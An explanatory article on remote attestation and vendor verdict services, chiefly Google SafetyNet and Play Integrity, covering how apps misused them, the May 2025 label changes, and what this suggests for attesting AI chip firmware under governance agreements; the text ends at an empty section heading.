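# Device integrity verdicts issued by vendors, and what they suggest for attesting AI chips

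## How a device's measurements become a verdict

In remote attestation, a device proves its hardware and software state to a distant party with a signed statement. The statement contains measurements, which are cryptographic hashes or version numbers that identify the firmware or software the device loaded. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one byte of the file changes.) Without this statement, the distant party would have to trust the operator. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology AMD's server processors use to shield a customer's workload from the machine's owner, lists what a dishonest operator could then do: run the workload unencrypted while claiming otherwise, alter the code before loading it, or substitute another program.

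Most parties that need to know whether a device can be trusted can do little with a list of hashes. Several companies therefore run verdict services, which are online verifiers that take in the measurements and return a short verdict, such as "meets device integrity". Google runs one for Android phones (Play Integrity, the successor to SafetyNet), and Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA run them for processors and graphics chips in data centres. People who work on AI governance are interested in similar arrangements for AI chips, under which a government or treaty body would learn that a chip has a required property without learning its exact firmware.

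The usual vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet protocols, published it in 2023 as an informational document, not a formal standard. The device is called the attester. The verifier compares the device's measurements with a policy and with reference values, which are the measurements expected from an acceptable device. The relying party acts on the result. An endorser vouches to the verifier that the device's measuring and signing can be trusted, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. The manufacturer typically fills both of these roles. A phone or chip maker that also runs its own verdict service is endorser, reference value provider and verifier.

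### From power-on to signed statement

In a hypothetical example, a visiting nurse carries a tablet, and a hospital records server should release patient files only to tablets in a sound state. The tablet is the attester and the server is the relying party.

The work starts when the nurse switches the tablet on. A small piece of read-only code runs first. It hashes the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), stores the hash in protected hardware, and only then runs the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel. Each layer measures the next one before handing over control, and no layer can rewrite the entry about itself. Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004), in *Property Attestation*, an IBM research report, describe how the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many PCs, stores these entries. Software adds a measurement $m$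 to a register $R$ by replacing the register's contents with a hash of the old contents and the new measurement together:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. A program that loads late cannot erase the trace of one that loaded earlier. The device also keeps an ordinary log of names and hashes, which needs no protection because an altered log will not reproduce the value in the register. This process ensures that bad software leaves a hash behind, but does not stop it from running.

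When the nurse asks for a file, the checking side sends the tablet a nonce, which is an unpredictable random number. The tablet signs the register values and the nonce together with its attestation key, a secret key that never leaves its protected hardware. An attacker who recorded a healthy tablet's signed statement last week cannot replay it today, because it contains an old nonce. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce shows only that the device signed after the challenge went out, and that the values it signed may be much older. If the tablet booted cleanly in March and picked up malware in June without a restart, the boot measurements it signs in July are still the clean ones from March.

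The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for the key, checks for revocation (a declaration that a key or certificate should no longer be trusted), checks the nonce, replays the log against the register, and compares each measurement with its reference values. A policy can require an exact match, or accept any member of a set or any version number within a range. The verifier signs its output, which may be a single yes or no or a longer list of findings. The relying party then applies its own policy. The hospital, for instance, may accept only tablets that it owns, and refuse a sound tablet of the same model in a stranger's hands.

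### The server receives the hashes

Suppose first that the hospital does its own checking, so that its server is both verifier and relying party. The server receives a signed bundle containing, say, a bootloader hash that begins 9f3c and a kernel hash that begins 41ab. Somebody at the hospital has to know whether 41ab identifies a good kernel. If the hospital uses four tablet models and the maker patches each one monthly, the hospital has 48 new kernel hashes to assess each year, plus any new bootloader hashes.

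Poritz and colleagues call this a lack of scalability, but they note that checking hashes directly is practical and efficient in a company network whose machines share a few stable configurations. In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble argued that outside such a network, a checker who cannot assess every operating system at every patch level will accept only a few mainstream ones. The rest fail because nobody had time to assess them. Sadeghi and Stüble worried that this would exclude Linux and other alternatives to the dominant vendors' products, and could lead to a monopoly.

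Receiving the hashes does not free the hospital from trusting the manufacturer either. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) distinguishes three cases. If the software is open source and anyone can rebuild it to the identical file, the verifier can compute the reference values from the source. If only the finished program is public, the verifier can still hash that program. If the program is secret, the vendor supplies only a list of hashes, and a match confirms only that "something with this digest is running". The verifier then has to trust the vendor that the program has no backdoor.

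The hospital also learns the exact patch level of every tablet. Anyone who steals that record can see which tablets run a vulnerable version and target them, a risk that Birkholz and colleagues raise about attestation evidence in general. Poritz and colleagues raise a privacy objection. The Trusted Platform Module can prove anonymously that a genuine chip is present, but a full list of the machine's software undoes much of that anonymity.

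### The server receives "pass"

The same tablet boots the same software and signs the same hashes, but this time they go to a verdict service that the tablet's maker runs. The service returns one signed word, "pass". The server checks one signature and releases the file.

The most common reason for this arrangement is that the hospital no longer needs anyone who can read a boot log. In a 2026 draft on reference values, listed among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, Birkholz, Fossati and their co-authors call it unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise evidence itself. The hospital also has no list of hashes to maintain, because the maker adds a hash to its own list when it patches the kernel. If the hospital later buys a second brand of tablet, that brand's verifier can return the same verdict for quite different firmware.

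The hospital also stops learning patch levels, but the verdict service still sees all of them, so the second route only limits disclosure to one party. A "pass" can reveal more than it seems to. Poritz and colleagues give the example of a checker who trusts statements from only one software vendor. A device that satisfies this checker reveals that it runs only that vendor's software. Similarly, how much a "pass" reveals about firmware depends on how many versions the service accepts. If it has approved only one version for a model, "pass" identifies the firmware as precisely as the hash would.

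In exchange, the hospital has mainly given up control over what counts as a "pass", because whoever runs the verifier decides which measurements are acceptable. If the maker starts requiring a security update from the past year, some tablets that passed the day before will fail, even though the tablets haven't changed and the hospital hasn't decided anything. The hospital can still set its own policy on the results, but a one-word result gives it little to base that policy on.

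The second route also moves the list of approved devices from the hospital to the maker. If the hospital's technicians build a hardened operating system for the tablets, on the first route they add its hash to their own server, but on the second they have to persuade the maker to add it, and the maker may have no reason to.

Finally, the verifier has to be online whenever a fresh verdict is due, so a server that relies on its verdicts stops getting them if the service stops. A server that appraises hashes itself can work from stored reference values, though it still needs current revocation data from somewhere.

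The tablet's owner now relies on the verifier to be discreet, and the hospital relies on it to be accurate. Poritz and colleagues, whose design uses a "verification proxy" as the verifier, suggested that the proxy run on a machine with one of a few known configurations and attest to its own software the old way, by hashes. Birkholz and colleagues allow for the same check. It would show the hospital that the verifier runs the intended software, but not that the policy loaded into that software is sensible.

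### Attesting a property

The idea that a relying party should learn about a device's properties rather than its hashes is older than any of these services. It goes back to trusted-computing research in 2004, when Sadeghi and Stüble named it property-based attestation. They defined a property as an aspect of a platform's behaviour that bears on some requirement, such as keeping processes strictly separate or having safeguards that conform to privacy law. Two machines with entirely different software may share a property. In their scheme, a third party that both sides trust examines a configuration and certifies that it has the property, and the relying party learns only the property. Poritz and colleagues had made a similar proposal in May of that year. *Property-based Remote Attestation* (Bechtold, 2005) noted that Vivek Haldar and colleagues had much the same aim, attestation that keeps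 the detailed configuration private. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) turned the idea into a concrete protocol, and *PAL*M* (2026) applies it to large generative models.

A bare "pass" counts as property attestation only if somebody has stated which property it stands for. Besides a short answer, Sadeghi and Stüble require, among other things, that relying parties be unable to favour particular configurations, that users control which property their machine attests, and that misbehaviour by the third party be detectable. A verdict service can give a short answer without meeting any of these other requirements.

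The weak point is the certification. Sadeghi and Stüble left the question of how to evaluate properties outside their paper, and conceded that determining them in practice was difficult, if not impossible. Imamura objects that a certificate of this kind proves only that the third party signed it, not that the third party inspected anything. He proposes running publicly known audit tools on the secret code inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine and can attest what runs inside it. The hardware then signs a statement that this tool, with these settings, gave this result for code with this hash. The prototype only checks the syntax of Python scripts and runs a security scanner over them, which is much simpler than auditing chip firmware. A developer can also run many audits and present only the favorable results, so Imamura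 advises relying parties to specify which audits they require.

The same two wishes conflict for AI chips. A regulator may want to know that a chip runs approved firmware, perhaps firmware that counts or reports computation. The maker wants to protect its design, and the owner does not want an outsider, possibly a rival state, to know which version runs where and what its weaknesses are. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, lists privacy-preserving verification among the things that international proposals depend on but that do not yet exist at the quality needed. Ordinary attestation is closer to being available. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI accelerators that can prove to a data provider, before any sensitive data moves, that they are genuine and run authorized firmware. The roles in attestation are harder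 to fill between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists among the open problems how to keep a chip's designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware updates, and how to show that the required firmware is present at all times, not just during checks. Phones and clouds suggest that a verdict of "approved firmware" would suit the regulator's problem, but nobody there has had to satisfy two hostile governments at once.

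### Wrong verdicts and missing ones

A false rejection is a failing verdict for a device that has the property the relying party cares about, and a false acceptance is a passing verdict for a device that lacks it. The more familiar term "false positive" is ambiguous because writers use it for both. Birkholz and colleagues use "false negative" for cases where a verifier discards good evidence, so for them a positive is a device that passes. Ansari writes of false positive rates in detecting AI training from power consumption, where a positive is a workload that the detector flags.

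Both definitions refer to the property the relying party cares about, which may differ from what the verifier's policy requires. The hospital cares that a tablet protects patient files. If its technicians' hardened system protects them better than the factory software, and the service rejects it as unknown, that is a false rejection even though the service applied its rules correctly. A verifier's owner who measures accuracy only against the policy will miss this error.

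False acceptances arise in several ways. The tablet that caught malware after a clean boot could still pass because, as Sadeghi and Stüble warned, boot measurements cover only a machine's initial state. A thief who extracts an attestation key can sign any measurements he likes. The approved list may contain firmware with an undiscovered flaw. A policy that accepts every kernel from a certain version upward saves the verifier much upkeep, but it will also accept the next release that turns out to be flawed.

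Sometimes no verdict arrives. A relying party fails open if it then lets the device through, and fails closed if it refuses. Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier as one way the process can fail. By default, their relying party does not treat a device as compliant until an authentic result shows that it is, which amounts to failing closed. If the hospital fails closed, an outage at the tablet maker keeps the nurse from seeing a patient's records even if the tablet is sound. Failing open avoids this, but an attacker with a compromised tablet can then get in just by blocking the connection to the verifier.

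Stored verdicts make the choice less stark, because a device can keep a signed result and present it again until it expires. A verdict valid for 24 hours can let the nurse keep working through a three-hour outage. But if somebody compromises the tablet an hour after the check, it can still pass as sound for the remaining 23 hours.

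## Google SafetyNet: two yes-or-no answers from undisclosed checks

SafetyNet Attestation was the verdict service that Google offered to Android app developers before Play Integrity. An app could have Google check whether the phone it was running on was genuine and unmodified, and Google replied with two booleans (true-or-false values). Rodriguez (2017), who advised app developers at Google, dates the launch to March 2015. Google shut the service down in January 2025.

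In *SafetyNet attestation, a building block for anti-abuse*, Basu, Benko and colleagues (2017) presented SafetyNet attestation as a way for a developer's server to tell genuine Android devices from less trusted sources of traffic. They advised developers to combine it with other evidence, such as what the user was trying to do. In *AttestLens*, a survey of more than 125,000 Android apps, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) quote this post, which may be why they date the service itself to 2017.

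### How a phone got its answer

Suppose a bank wanted to check a customer's phone at login. The phone was the attester, Google was the verifier, and the bank was the relying party. The bank's server sent its app a nonce, and the app passed it to Google Play services, the Google software that runs in the background on most Android phones. Play services inspected the phone and sent its findings to Google's servers, which assessed the phone and returned a signed answer. Play services handed the answer to the app, which forwarded it to the bank's server. The bank's server had to check the signature and the nonce before deciding whether to let the customer in.

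Most of what outsiders know about the inspection comes from security researchers who reverse-engineered the code. Two of them, Mulliner and Kozyrakis (2017), found in *Inside Android’s SafetyNet Attestation* that Play services downloaded a signed file of code from Google while the phone was running, and that Google replaced the file every couple of months. They list 33 modules in the file. One looked for files left behind by rooting, which means gaining full administrative control over a phone. Another recorded the kernel version, the security patch level and whether the bootloader was locked. Google also compared the phone with profiles of models that had passed its compatibility tests. It used only some of the collected data to reach its verdict.

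In textbook attestation, protected hardware signs the measurements. In SafetyNet's early years, by contrast, ordinary software on the phone gathered most of the evidence, and Google signed the answer. The signature proved that Google had issued the answer, but not that the phone's evidence was accurate. Google later used hardware-backed evidence from phones that could supply it, generally those that shipped with Android 8 or newer.

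### What the two booleans meant

The more lenient boolean, basicIntegrity, was true if Google saw no sign that anyone had tampered with the device. The stricter one, ctsProfileMatch, was true only if the device also matched the profile of a model that had passed Android's Compatibility Test Suite and that Google had certified. The developer documentation from Google gives the combinations:

| What sent the request | basicIntegrity | ctsProfileMatch |
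|---|---|---|
| Certified phone in its original state | true | true |
| Certified phone with an unlocked bootloader | true | false |
| Genuine phone whose maker never applied for certification | true | false |
| Phone with a replacement operating system, not rooted | true | false |
| Phone with signs of rooting or other compromise | false | false |
| Phone with signs of an active attack, such as intercepted system calls | false | false |
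| Emulator (a program that imitates a phone) | false | false |
| Script with no device behind it | false | false |

No device type got a true ctsProfileMatch with a false basicIntegrity, so the two booleans amounted to three grades. The middle grade, a true basicIntegrity with a false ctsProfileMatch, covered both phones with unlocked bootloaders and phones whose makers had never applied for certification. An unlocked bootloader lets someone load a different operating system, which a bank might reasonably worry about, but an uncertified phone may be exactly as it left the factory. A bank that required ctsProfileMatch rejected both kinds, and if it cared only about tampering, it was wrong to reject uncertified phones that hadn't been altered.

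Getting "true" for both answers also proved less than it seemed to. Mulliner and Kozyrakis point out that the service did not warn about vulnerable phones, even though Google collected the patch level. A certified phone with well-known security holes could therefore pass both checks. On Android 4 and 5, the service could not read the boot state, so it could not detect an unlocked bootloader. A bank's server got the same "true" for an old phone as for a new one, although Google had less evidence about the old one.

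### Why Google kept the checks secret

Before SafetyNet, developers who wanted to detect rooted phones wrote their own checks. A typical check looked for a program called "su" in a particular folder. Attackers could read the app's code to find which file it looked for, then rename the file or delete the check. Mulliner and Kozyrakis explain that SafetyNet made this harder in two ways. Google decided the result on a server that attackers could not edit, and attackers had to work out which of the collected data mattered before they could fake it convincingly. Google could also change the checks in its next update, and it kept several data collectors switched off until a new threat called for them.

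At first, anyone who downloaded the code could read it fairly easily. In October 2016 Google began to obfuscate it, scrambling names and structure to make it hard to follow. Later it moved checks into a virtual machine, a software imitation of a processor, which ran instructions in Google's own format. *DroidGuard* (2022) had to reverse-engineer that virtual machine to determine how SafetyNet worked.

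The secrecy also made SafetyNet hard for honest developers to understand. Y-Security's *Testing Resiliency Against Reverse Engineering*, a guide for people who test mobile apps, warns that SafetyNet's workings were poorly documented and could change at any time. Sources even disagree about which of the two booleans came first. Rodriguez writes that Google started with basicIntegrity and added ctsProfileMatch later, but Kozyrakis, in his series *Inside SafetyNet*, describes basicIntegrity as a new value that appeared in responses before Google documented it. Kozyrakis is probably right, because a response from November 2015 that he and Mulliner reproduce contains ctsProfileMatch but not basicIntegrity.

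Suppose a customer complained to the bank that the app would not run. The bank's developer could see that basicIntegrity was true and ctsProfileMatch was false, but at least three explanations in the table fit that result. Sometimes the response also had an "advice" field, with codes that meant "lock the bootloader" or "restore the factory software." This was useful if the customer had modified the phone, but restoring the factory software would presumably have changed nothing if the phone's maker had never applied for certification.

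SafetyNet returned less information for worse failures. When a phone failed basicIntegrity, the response could lack the app's name and certificate hash, because Google could not reliably tell which app had sent the request. Mulliner and Kozyrakis complain that Google mentioned this only in a side note, without an example. Other responses contained only "internal_error" and no verdict. The developer could retry but could not see what had gone wrong.

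Google conceded in its terms of service that there was "a chance of both false positives and false negatives" in SafetyNet's verdicts, but gave no rate for either. A developer who suspected a false rejection had no list of checks to compare the phone against. Google's mailing list for SafetyNet users, *SafetyNet API Clients* on Google Groups, was an announcement list where only the owners could post. As a workaround, Google, like Mulliner and Kozyrakis, advised developers to keep a list of customers or devices for which their server would ignore SafetyNet's verdict.

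### What app developers did with the answers

Even a correct verdict helps only if the relying party uses it properly. Ibrahim, Imran and Bianchi (2021), in *SafetyNOT*, examined how apps did this. They assumed an attacker who controls the phone and can modify the app, but who cannot make SafetyNet itself return a wrong answer. (In practice attackers sometimes could, but the study set that aside.)

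Ibrahim and colleagues started with 163,773 apps, whose names they took from the top charts of every category in Google's app store. They searched the apps' code for the word "safetynet", which survives the usual obfuscation. Many of the matches were irrelevant because Google's software library uses the same word for other services. The researchers therefore installed the remaining candidates on a Pixel 3a phone, automatically tapped and swiped through each for about ten seconds, and recorded whether it requested an attestation. Sixty-two apps did, and the researchers analyzed these by hand. None of the 62 used the service fully correctly.

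The most common mistake, found in 32 apps (52%), was checking the answer on the phone. Anyone who controls the phone can alter the app to treat every answer as a pass. Ten restaurant apps, including Del Taco's, had this flaw because they used the same third-party library, whose code continued only if basicIntegrity was true. Del Taco's app sent nothing to a server, so the company could not know what Google had answered.

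Other apps did involve a server but omitted protections needed to trust the answer. Four sent the server only selected values, usually the two booleans, without Google's signature. In one of them, Geon, an augmented reality app in which users earn gift cards, an attacker could change "false" to "true" in transit. Eleven apps generated the nonce on the phone, which let an attacker submit an old answer from a healthy phone. In another 11 cases, the server received the signed answer but skipped some of the checks. TextNow, a messaging app, rejected answers with a wrong nonce or an invalid signature but did not check which certificate had signed the app, so its server accepted a modified copy of TextNow.

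Fourteen apps requested an attestation only when the user first opened them, so an attacker could open the app once on a clean phone and tamper with the phone afterwards. Twenty did not handle errors properly, which an attacker could exploit by causing an error on purpose. Two left out the key that Google required with every request, so every request failed. These two were PayPal's Mobile Cash app, with more than 100 million downloads, and DigiLocker, with more than 10 million. Several apps made more than one of these mistakes.

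Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to defeat the apps, and succeeded with 21 out of 33. Their detailed results show that they bypassed SafetyNet in 16 out of 19 apps, or 84%, and defeated 5 out of 14 others that ran their own checks alongside SafetyNet. Their introduction, however, states that 21 apps changed their behaviour when they detected tampering, and that the researchers bypassed SafetyNet in 16 of these, or 84%. Since 16 out of 21 is 76%, the 21 seems to be the total number of apps they defeated. Five of the apps they failed to defeat did not rely on SafetyNet's answer to detect tampering, so they are not evidence that anyone was using it well.

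The study probably missed some of the more careful developers. Its automated taps could not log in to an account, so it did not detect apps that requested an attestation only at login or before a payment, the points at which Google recommended checks. The "none of 62" result therefore describes popular apps that called SafetyNet soon after opening, and may be too harsh a summary of all apps that used the service.

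Still, the study shows that a relying party can fail to enforce a sound verdict. When the Del Taco app accepted a rooted phone that had requested an attestation, Google's verdict could have been correct. Google could have missed this problem even if it had measured its own false acceptances and false rejections perfectly.

### Google had warned developers

In November 2017, more than three years before the study, Rodriguez published a list of ten common mistakes with SafetyNet. Rodriguez told developers to get a key, to create the nonce on their server, and to act on the answer there and not on the phone. Rodriguez also told them to check the other fields in the response as well as the two booleans, and not to use Google's test service in a finished app (Ibrahim and colleagues found one that did). Google had therefore already publicly described most of the mistakes in the study.

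Ibrahim and colleagues suggest some reasons why developers made these mistakes anyway. A third-party library runs inside the app and has no access to the developer's server, so it can only check the answer on the phone. Developers may also have copied sample apps, including one from Google, that checked the answer on the phone. Google supplied code for checking answers on a server only in Java and C#. In the notes with its server sample on GitHub, Google warned that the sample did not cover every part of verification and did not show how the app should communicate with the server, which is the step that the 32 apps got wrong.

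Programmers misuse other security tools besides SafetyNet. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2023) reviewed 69 papers on such misuse in *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs*, and attribute much of it to complicated designs, poor documentation and insecure example code. In one study they cite, nearly 95% of ten thousand Android apps misused cryptography at least once. MacDonald and Herwig write that Google explicitly designed Play Integrity to eliminate the kinds of misuse that Ibrahim and colleagues had found.

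Rodriguez also wrote that an attestation was a spot check, so a phone that passed now might not have passed yesterday. It described the device, not the intentions of its user. Some abusers would pass and some loyal customers would fail, so he suggested that developers consider not blocking anyone on a failed attestation alone. Another reason for caution was that each key allowed 10,000 requests a day by default, and an app that became popular could use these up and start receiving errors instead of verdicts.

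Advice on such errors conflicted. Ibrahim and colleagues wanted an app to retry and, if it still got no answer, to treat the phone as if it had failed the check. Google likewise told developers in its documentation to assume that a persistent error might come from an attacker. But Rodriguez told them not to block all their users when the quota ran out, and Mulliner and Kozyrakis recommended building servers that could ignore attestation failures during an outage. Some of the 20 apps that carried on after an error may have been failing open on purpose. It is hard to tell from outside a company whether its developers chose this or just never wrote code to handle the error.

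## Google Play Integrity: graded labels whose meaning changed in 2025

Play Integrity replaced SafetyNet. A developer's server still queries Google about the phone connecting to it, but Google's reply now also covers the app and the user's account, and it grades the phone with labels instead of SafetyNet's two booleans. In May 2025 Google changed what the labels require, so some phones lost a label even though nobody had altered the phone or the app checking it.

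*DROIDCCT* (2026), a collaboration with Google, tested phones' cryptographic code as part of the Play Integrity check. Google drew a random sample from more than 2.5 billion devices, and the resulting dataset covers 600 million. The researchers reasoned that users had already consented to checks of this kind. Google can evidently expand what the check inspects without any action by the phone's owner or the app's developer.

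### How a request works

Suppose a customer uses a bank's app to send £200 to a friend. Google's *Make a standard API request* describes the steps. When the app opens, it asks Google Play to prepare for a check, and Google Play stores part of the attestation information on the phone. When the customer taps "send", the app hashes the details of the transfer and passes the hash to Google Play, which returns a signed and encrypted token. The app sends the token to the bank's server along with the transfer. The server forwards the token to Google, which decrypts it, verifies it and returns a readable verdict containing the same hash. The bank then hashes the transfer it received. If somebody changed £200 to £2,000 on the way, the two hashes differ and the bank can refuse the transfer.

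Because the token is encrypted, an app cannot read it on the phone. This prevents the most common mistake that Ibrahim and colleagues found in apps that used SafetyNet, which was checking Google's answer there. Google also protects against replay by blanking the verdicts in a token if a server tries to decrypt it repeatedly. An attacker can still edit the app to ignore a refusal from the bank's server, so the server has to block the transfer itself, not just tell the app to stop.

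The new path also makes the bank more dependent on Google. The bank's server could check the signature on a SafetyNet answer by itself, but it needs Google's help to read each of these tokens.

According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, a standard request typically takes a few hundred milliseconds. It is fast because Google reuses some data it gathered earlier, so part of the verdict may describe the phone as it was before the request. A developer who wants a fresh assessment can make a "classic" request, which takes a few seconds and uses a nonce, as SafetyNet did. Google recommends classic requests only for rare and especially valuable actions. It also advises developers not to store verdicts, because an attacker could obtain a verdict on an uncompromised phone and present it from somewhere else.

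### The three labels

Google calls the labels MEETS_BASIC_INTEGRITY, MEETS_DEVICE_INTEGRITY and MEETS_STRONG_INTEGRITY. Their requirements depend on the phone's version of Android, as Google's *Integrity verdicts* and the overview explain:

| Label | Android 13 and later | Android 12 and earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A physical device with an attestation key that traces back to Google. It may be uncertified, and its bootloader may be unlocked. | The device passes basic system checks. It may be uncertified, and its bootloader may be unlocked. |
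| Device | Hardware-backed proof that the bootloader is locked and that the device loaded a certified manufacturer's version of Android. | A genuine, certified device. Google uses hardware-backed evidence if the device can supply it and software evidence if not. |
| Strong | Everything the device label requires, plus security updates from the past year for every partition of the device. | Hardware-backed proof that the device booted soundly. The device needs no recent security update. |

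The hardware-backed proof comes from Android Platform Key Attestation. Protected hardware inside the phone uses a key that Google provisioned to sign a record of how the phone booted. This is much closer to textbook attestation than SafetyNet was at first.

A phone receives every label whose conditions it meets, so a phone with the strong label normally has all three. By default, developers see only the device label. Those who publish through Google Play can opt in to the other two, and to a field called device attributes that gives the phone's Android version.

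If a phone earns no label that the developer can see, the field is blank. Google says a blank is a sign of an attack, a compromised system, or an emulator. But a phone with an uncertified operating system, such as the security-focused Android version GrapheneOS, cannot earn the device label. A developer who has not opted in to the basic label therefore also sees a blank for that phone, even if nobody has compromised it. SafetyNet's ctsProfileMatch was ambiguous in much the same way.

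Google also kept the word "basic" while greatly changing what it means. A rooted phone should have failed SafetyNet's basicIntegrity, but on Android 13 and later it can earn Play Integrity's basic label if it can produce a key attestation. Developers who moved from SafetyNet therefore can't rely on "basic" to exclude rooted phones. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, the label indicates only that the check happened on a physical Android device, and Google cannot guarantee that this device isn't relaying answers for a virtual one.

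Even the strong label mainly reflects how the phone started. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) objects that Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent measure software only when it loads and do not check it while it runs. This may be slightly too sweeping, because Google lists interference with running code among the causes of a blank verdict and offers optional warnings about malware and other apps that could control the screen.

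### From a verdict to a decision

Here is a shortened verdict for the £200 transfer, adapted from Google's samples:

```json
{
  "requestDetails": {
    "requestPackageName": "com.example.bank",
    "requestHash": "2cp24z...",
    "timestampMillis": "1790000000000"
  },
  "appIntegrity": {
    "appRecognitionVerdict": "PLAY_RECOGNIZED"
  },
  "deviceIntegrity": {
    "deviceRecognitionVerdict": [
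      "MEETS_BASIC_INTEGRITY",
      "MEETS_DEVICE_INTEGRITY"
    ],
    "deviceAttributes": { "sdkVersion": 33 }
  },
  "accountDetails": {
    "appLicensingVerdict": "LICENSED"
  }
}
```

The bank's server first confirms that the hash matches the transfer and that the timestamp is recent. It then checks that Google recognises the app as genuine and that the customer got it from Google Play. After that, it checks the phone. An sdkVersion of 33 means Android 13, and the phone has the basic and device labels but not the strong one.

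Google recommends that developers respond in tiers and not with a plain yes or no. It ranks combinations of label and Android version by how far a developer should trust them. The right-hand column below is a hypothetical policy for the bank:

| Phone's best result, from most to least trusted | What the bank might do |
|---|---|
| Strong, on Android 13 or later | Allow transfers |
| Device on Android 13 or later, or strong on Android 12 or earlier | Allow transfers up to a daily limit |
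| Device, on Android 12 or earlier | Allow small transfers after an extra identity check |
| Basic only | Show the balance but allow no transfers |
| No label | Refuse, and direct the customer to a branch |

The phone in the sample is in the second row, so the £200 goes through if the customer is under the daily limit. Google suggests a similar range of outcomes, from "allow" through "allow with limits" to "deny". It argues that attackers find a range harder to imitate than a yes or no.

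Several coarse labels together can disclose more than any one of them. On Android 13, the strong label requires the device label plus recent security updates. This phone has the device label but not the strong one, so the bank can infer that some part of its system has had no security update in the past year. The bank doesn't learn the exact version, but it learns that the phone is probably vulnerable to some publicly known attacks.

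### The May 2025 change

Google gave developers about five months' notice. *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private* (Elliott, 2024), published on 3 December 2024, announced stricter verdicts for Android 13 and later. New users of the service got them at once, while existing users could opt in early or be moved automatically in May 2025. At Google's developer conference that May, a Google manager said the stronger verdicts were going out to all developers "with no additional developer work required" (Android Authority, *Google Play’s latest security change may break many Android apps*, 2025).

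Google made two main changes to the labels, both for Android 13 and later. It required hardware-backed evidence for all three labels and added the one-year update requirement to the strong label. As a result, since May 2025 the device label on those versions has meant what the strong label used to mean, which is hardware-backed proof of a sound boot. For developers who wanted to keep the old meaning of "strong", Google published a few lines of code that check for the strong label on Android 12 and earlier and for the device label on newer versions.

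Elliott gave speed, resistance to attack and privacy as the reasons for the change. Google estimated that it would collect and evaluate about 90% fewer signals from each phone to produce the default verdict, and that the delay could fall by up to 80%. Such a large reduction is plausible because one signed boot record can replace many separate observations by software. A verifier can therefore sometimes reach a better-founded verdict while learning less about the device. But both numbers come from Google alone, and the optional parts of the verdict still need additional signals.

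The new definition of the device label is also more specific. In May 2024 Google said only that such a phone "passes system integrity checks and meets Android compatibility requirements", without naming the checks. The current definition for Android 13 and later specifies a locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's system, which brings the label closer to property attestation.

### How many passes disappeared

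Google estimated that device and basic labels would each fall by about 0.4% and strong labels by about 14.5%, on average, with the figures varying from app to app. It said the fall in device labels would be small because it had already been using hardware-backed evidence on Android 13 and later. Android Authority wrote that only the strong label had used such evidence before, which is hard to reconcile with Google's account.

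It did not specify whether the 14.5% was a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. Suppose that 60% of an app's checks returned the strong label before the change. If the fall is relative, the new share is

$$60\% \times (1 - 0.145) = 51.3\%.$$

If it is in percentage points, the new share is

$$60\% - 14.5\% = 45.5\%.$$

For an app that makes a million checks, this is the difference between losing 87,000 and 145,000 strong results. A developer who blocked every phone without the strong label would want to know which to expect.

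The total loss may have been larger. On Android 13 and later, Google also began to withhold optional parts of the verdict from apps that Google Play had not installed or updated, and it estimated that about 7% fewer responses would include these parts. The basic and strong labels are both optional, yet Google expected basic labels to fall by only 0.4%, so its estimates for individual labels probably exclude this effect.

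An average also doesn't show which phones failed. After the switch, a phone could lose the strong label while one with older software and older security fixes kept it. For example, a phone on Android 14 that last received security updates in March 2024 could earn the strong label in April 2025 but not after the switch, even though neither its software nor the app had changed. A phone on Android 12 that last received an update in 2022 could keep its strong label because the new requirement did not apply to it.

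If a bank wanted to know only that nobody had tampered with the Android 14 phone, the missing label was a false rejection. For a bank that wanted phones with recent fixes, the April pass had been a false acceptance, which Google had now corrected. No single definition could have satisfied both banks. That is a good argument for offering several labels, but not for changing what an existing label means.

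Under the new rule, a phone also loses the strong label a year after its maker stops issuing updates, even if nothing else about the phone has changed. A recent date on the phone's settings screen doesn't guarantee a pass, because Google requires recent updates both for Android itself and for the manufacturer's own partition. Bayton's *FAQ*, a reference for people who manage company phones, has an entry on unmodified phones that fail for this reason.

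### Adjusting to the new meanings

Some relying parties responded to the stricter service by changing their own rules. The mobile game Ingress uses Play Integrity to detect bots and cheats. In *Updating our Google Play Integrity API settings*, its developers announced that they would opt in to the changes early, on 24 February 2025, and start checking for the more lenient basic label plus device attributes. They hoped to admit more of the phones that legitimate players used.

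Microsoft initially delayed the change for its customers. Its Intune service lets employers set rules for the phones that staff use at work, including one called "Check strong integrity". In *Changes to Google Play strong integrity for Android 13 or above*, Bennett (2025) explained that Microsoft had adjusted Intune, broadly following Google's backward-compatibility advice, but would enforce Google's new definition by 30 September 2025. For a few months, a phone could pass Intune's strong check and still lack Google's strong label. An employer who set the rule in 2024 and left it alone was therefore relying on both Google's definition and Microsoft's temporary adjustment.

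Bennett advised administrators to find out-of-date phones before the deadline by setting a minimum patch date. Intune accepted only a fixed date, so administrators had to move it forward by hand, whereas Google's one-year window moves automatically. The change affected only employers whose policies checked for strong integrity, but one administrator complained below the post that his team had spent days scrambling because Microsoft's wording suggested the change would block all old phones. Some organisations do not check for strong integrity. The University of Windsor's *Device Compliance* rules, for instance, require Android 13 or later and the basic and device checks.

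Some descriptions of the labels are out of date. Veridium's *Device Integrity*, the documentation for an identity product, still gave the older definitions in August 2026. *I-HITL* (2026), a paper on keeping humans in control of automated actions, describes the device verdict as stating whether a phone is certified, has a locked bootloader and an unmodified system, and has recent security patches. Google's labels can express all of that, but only the strong label on Android 13 and later covers patches. A service that relied on this description and checked for the device label would accept phones without recent security patches.

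### Company phones that lost their verdicts

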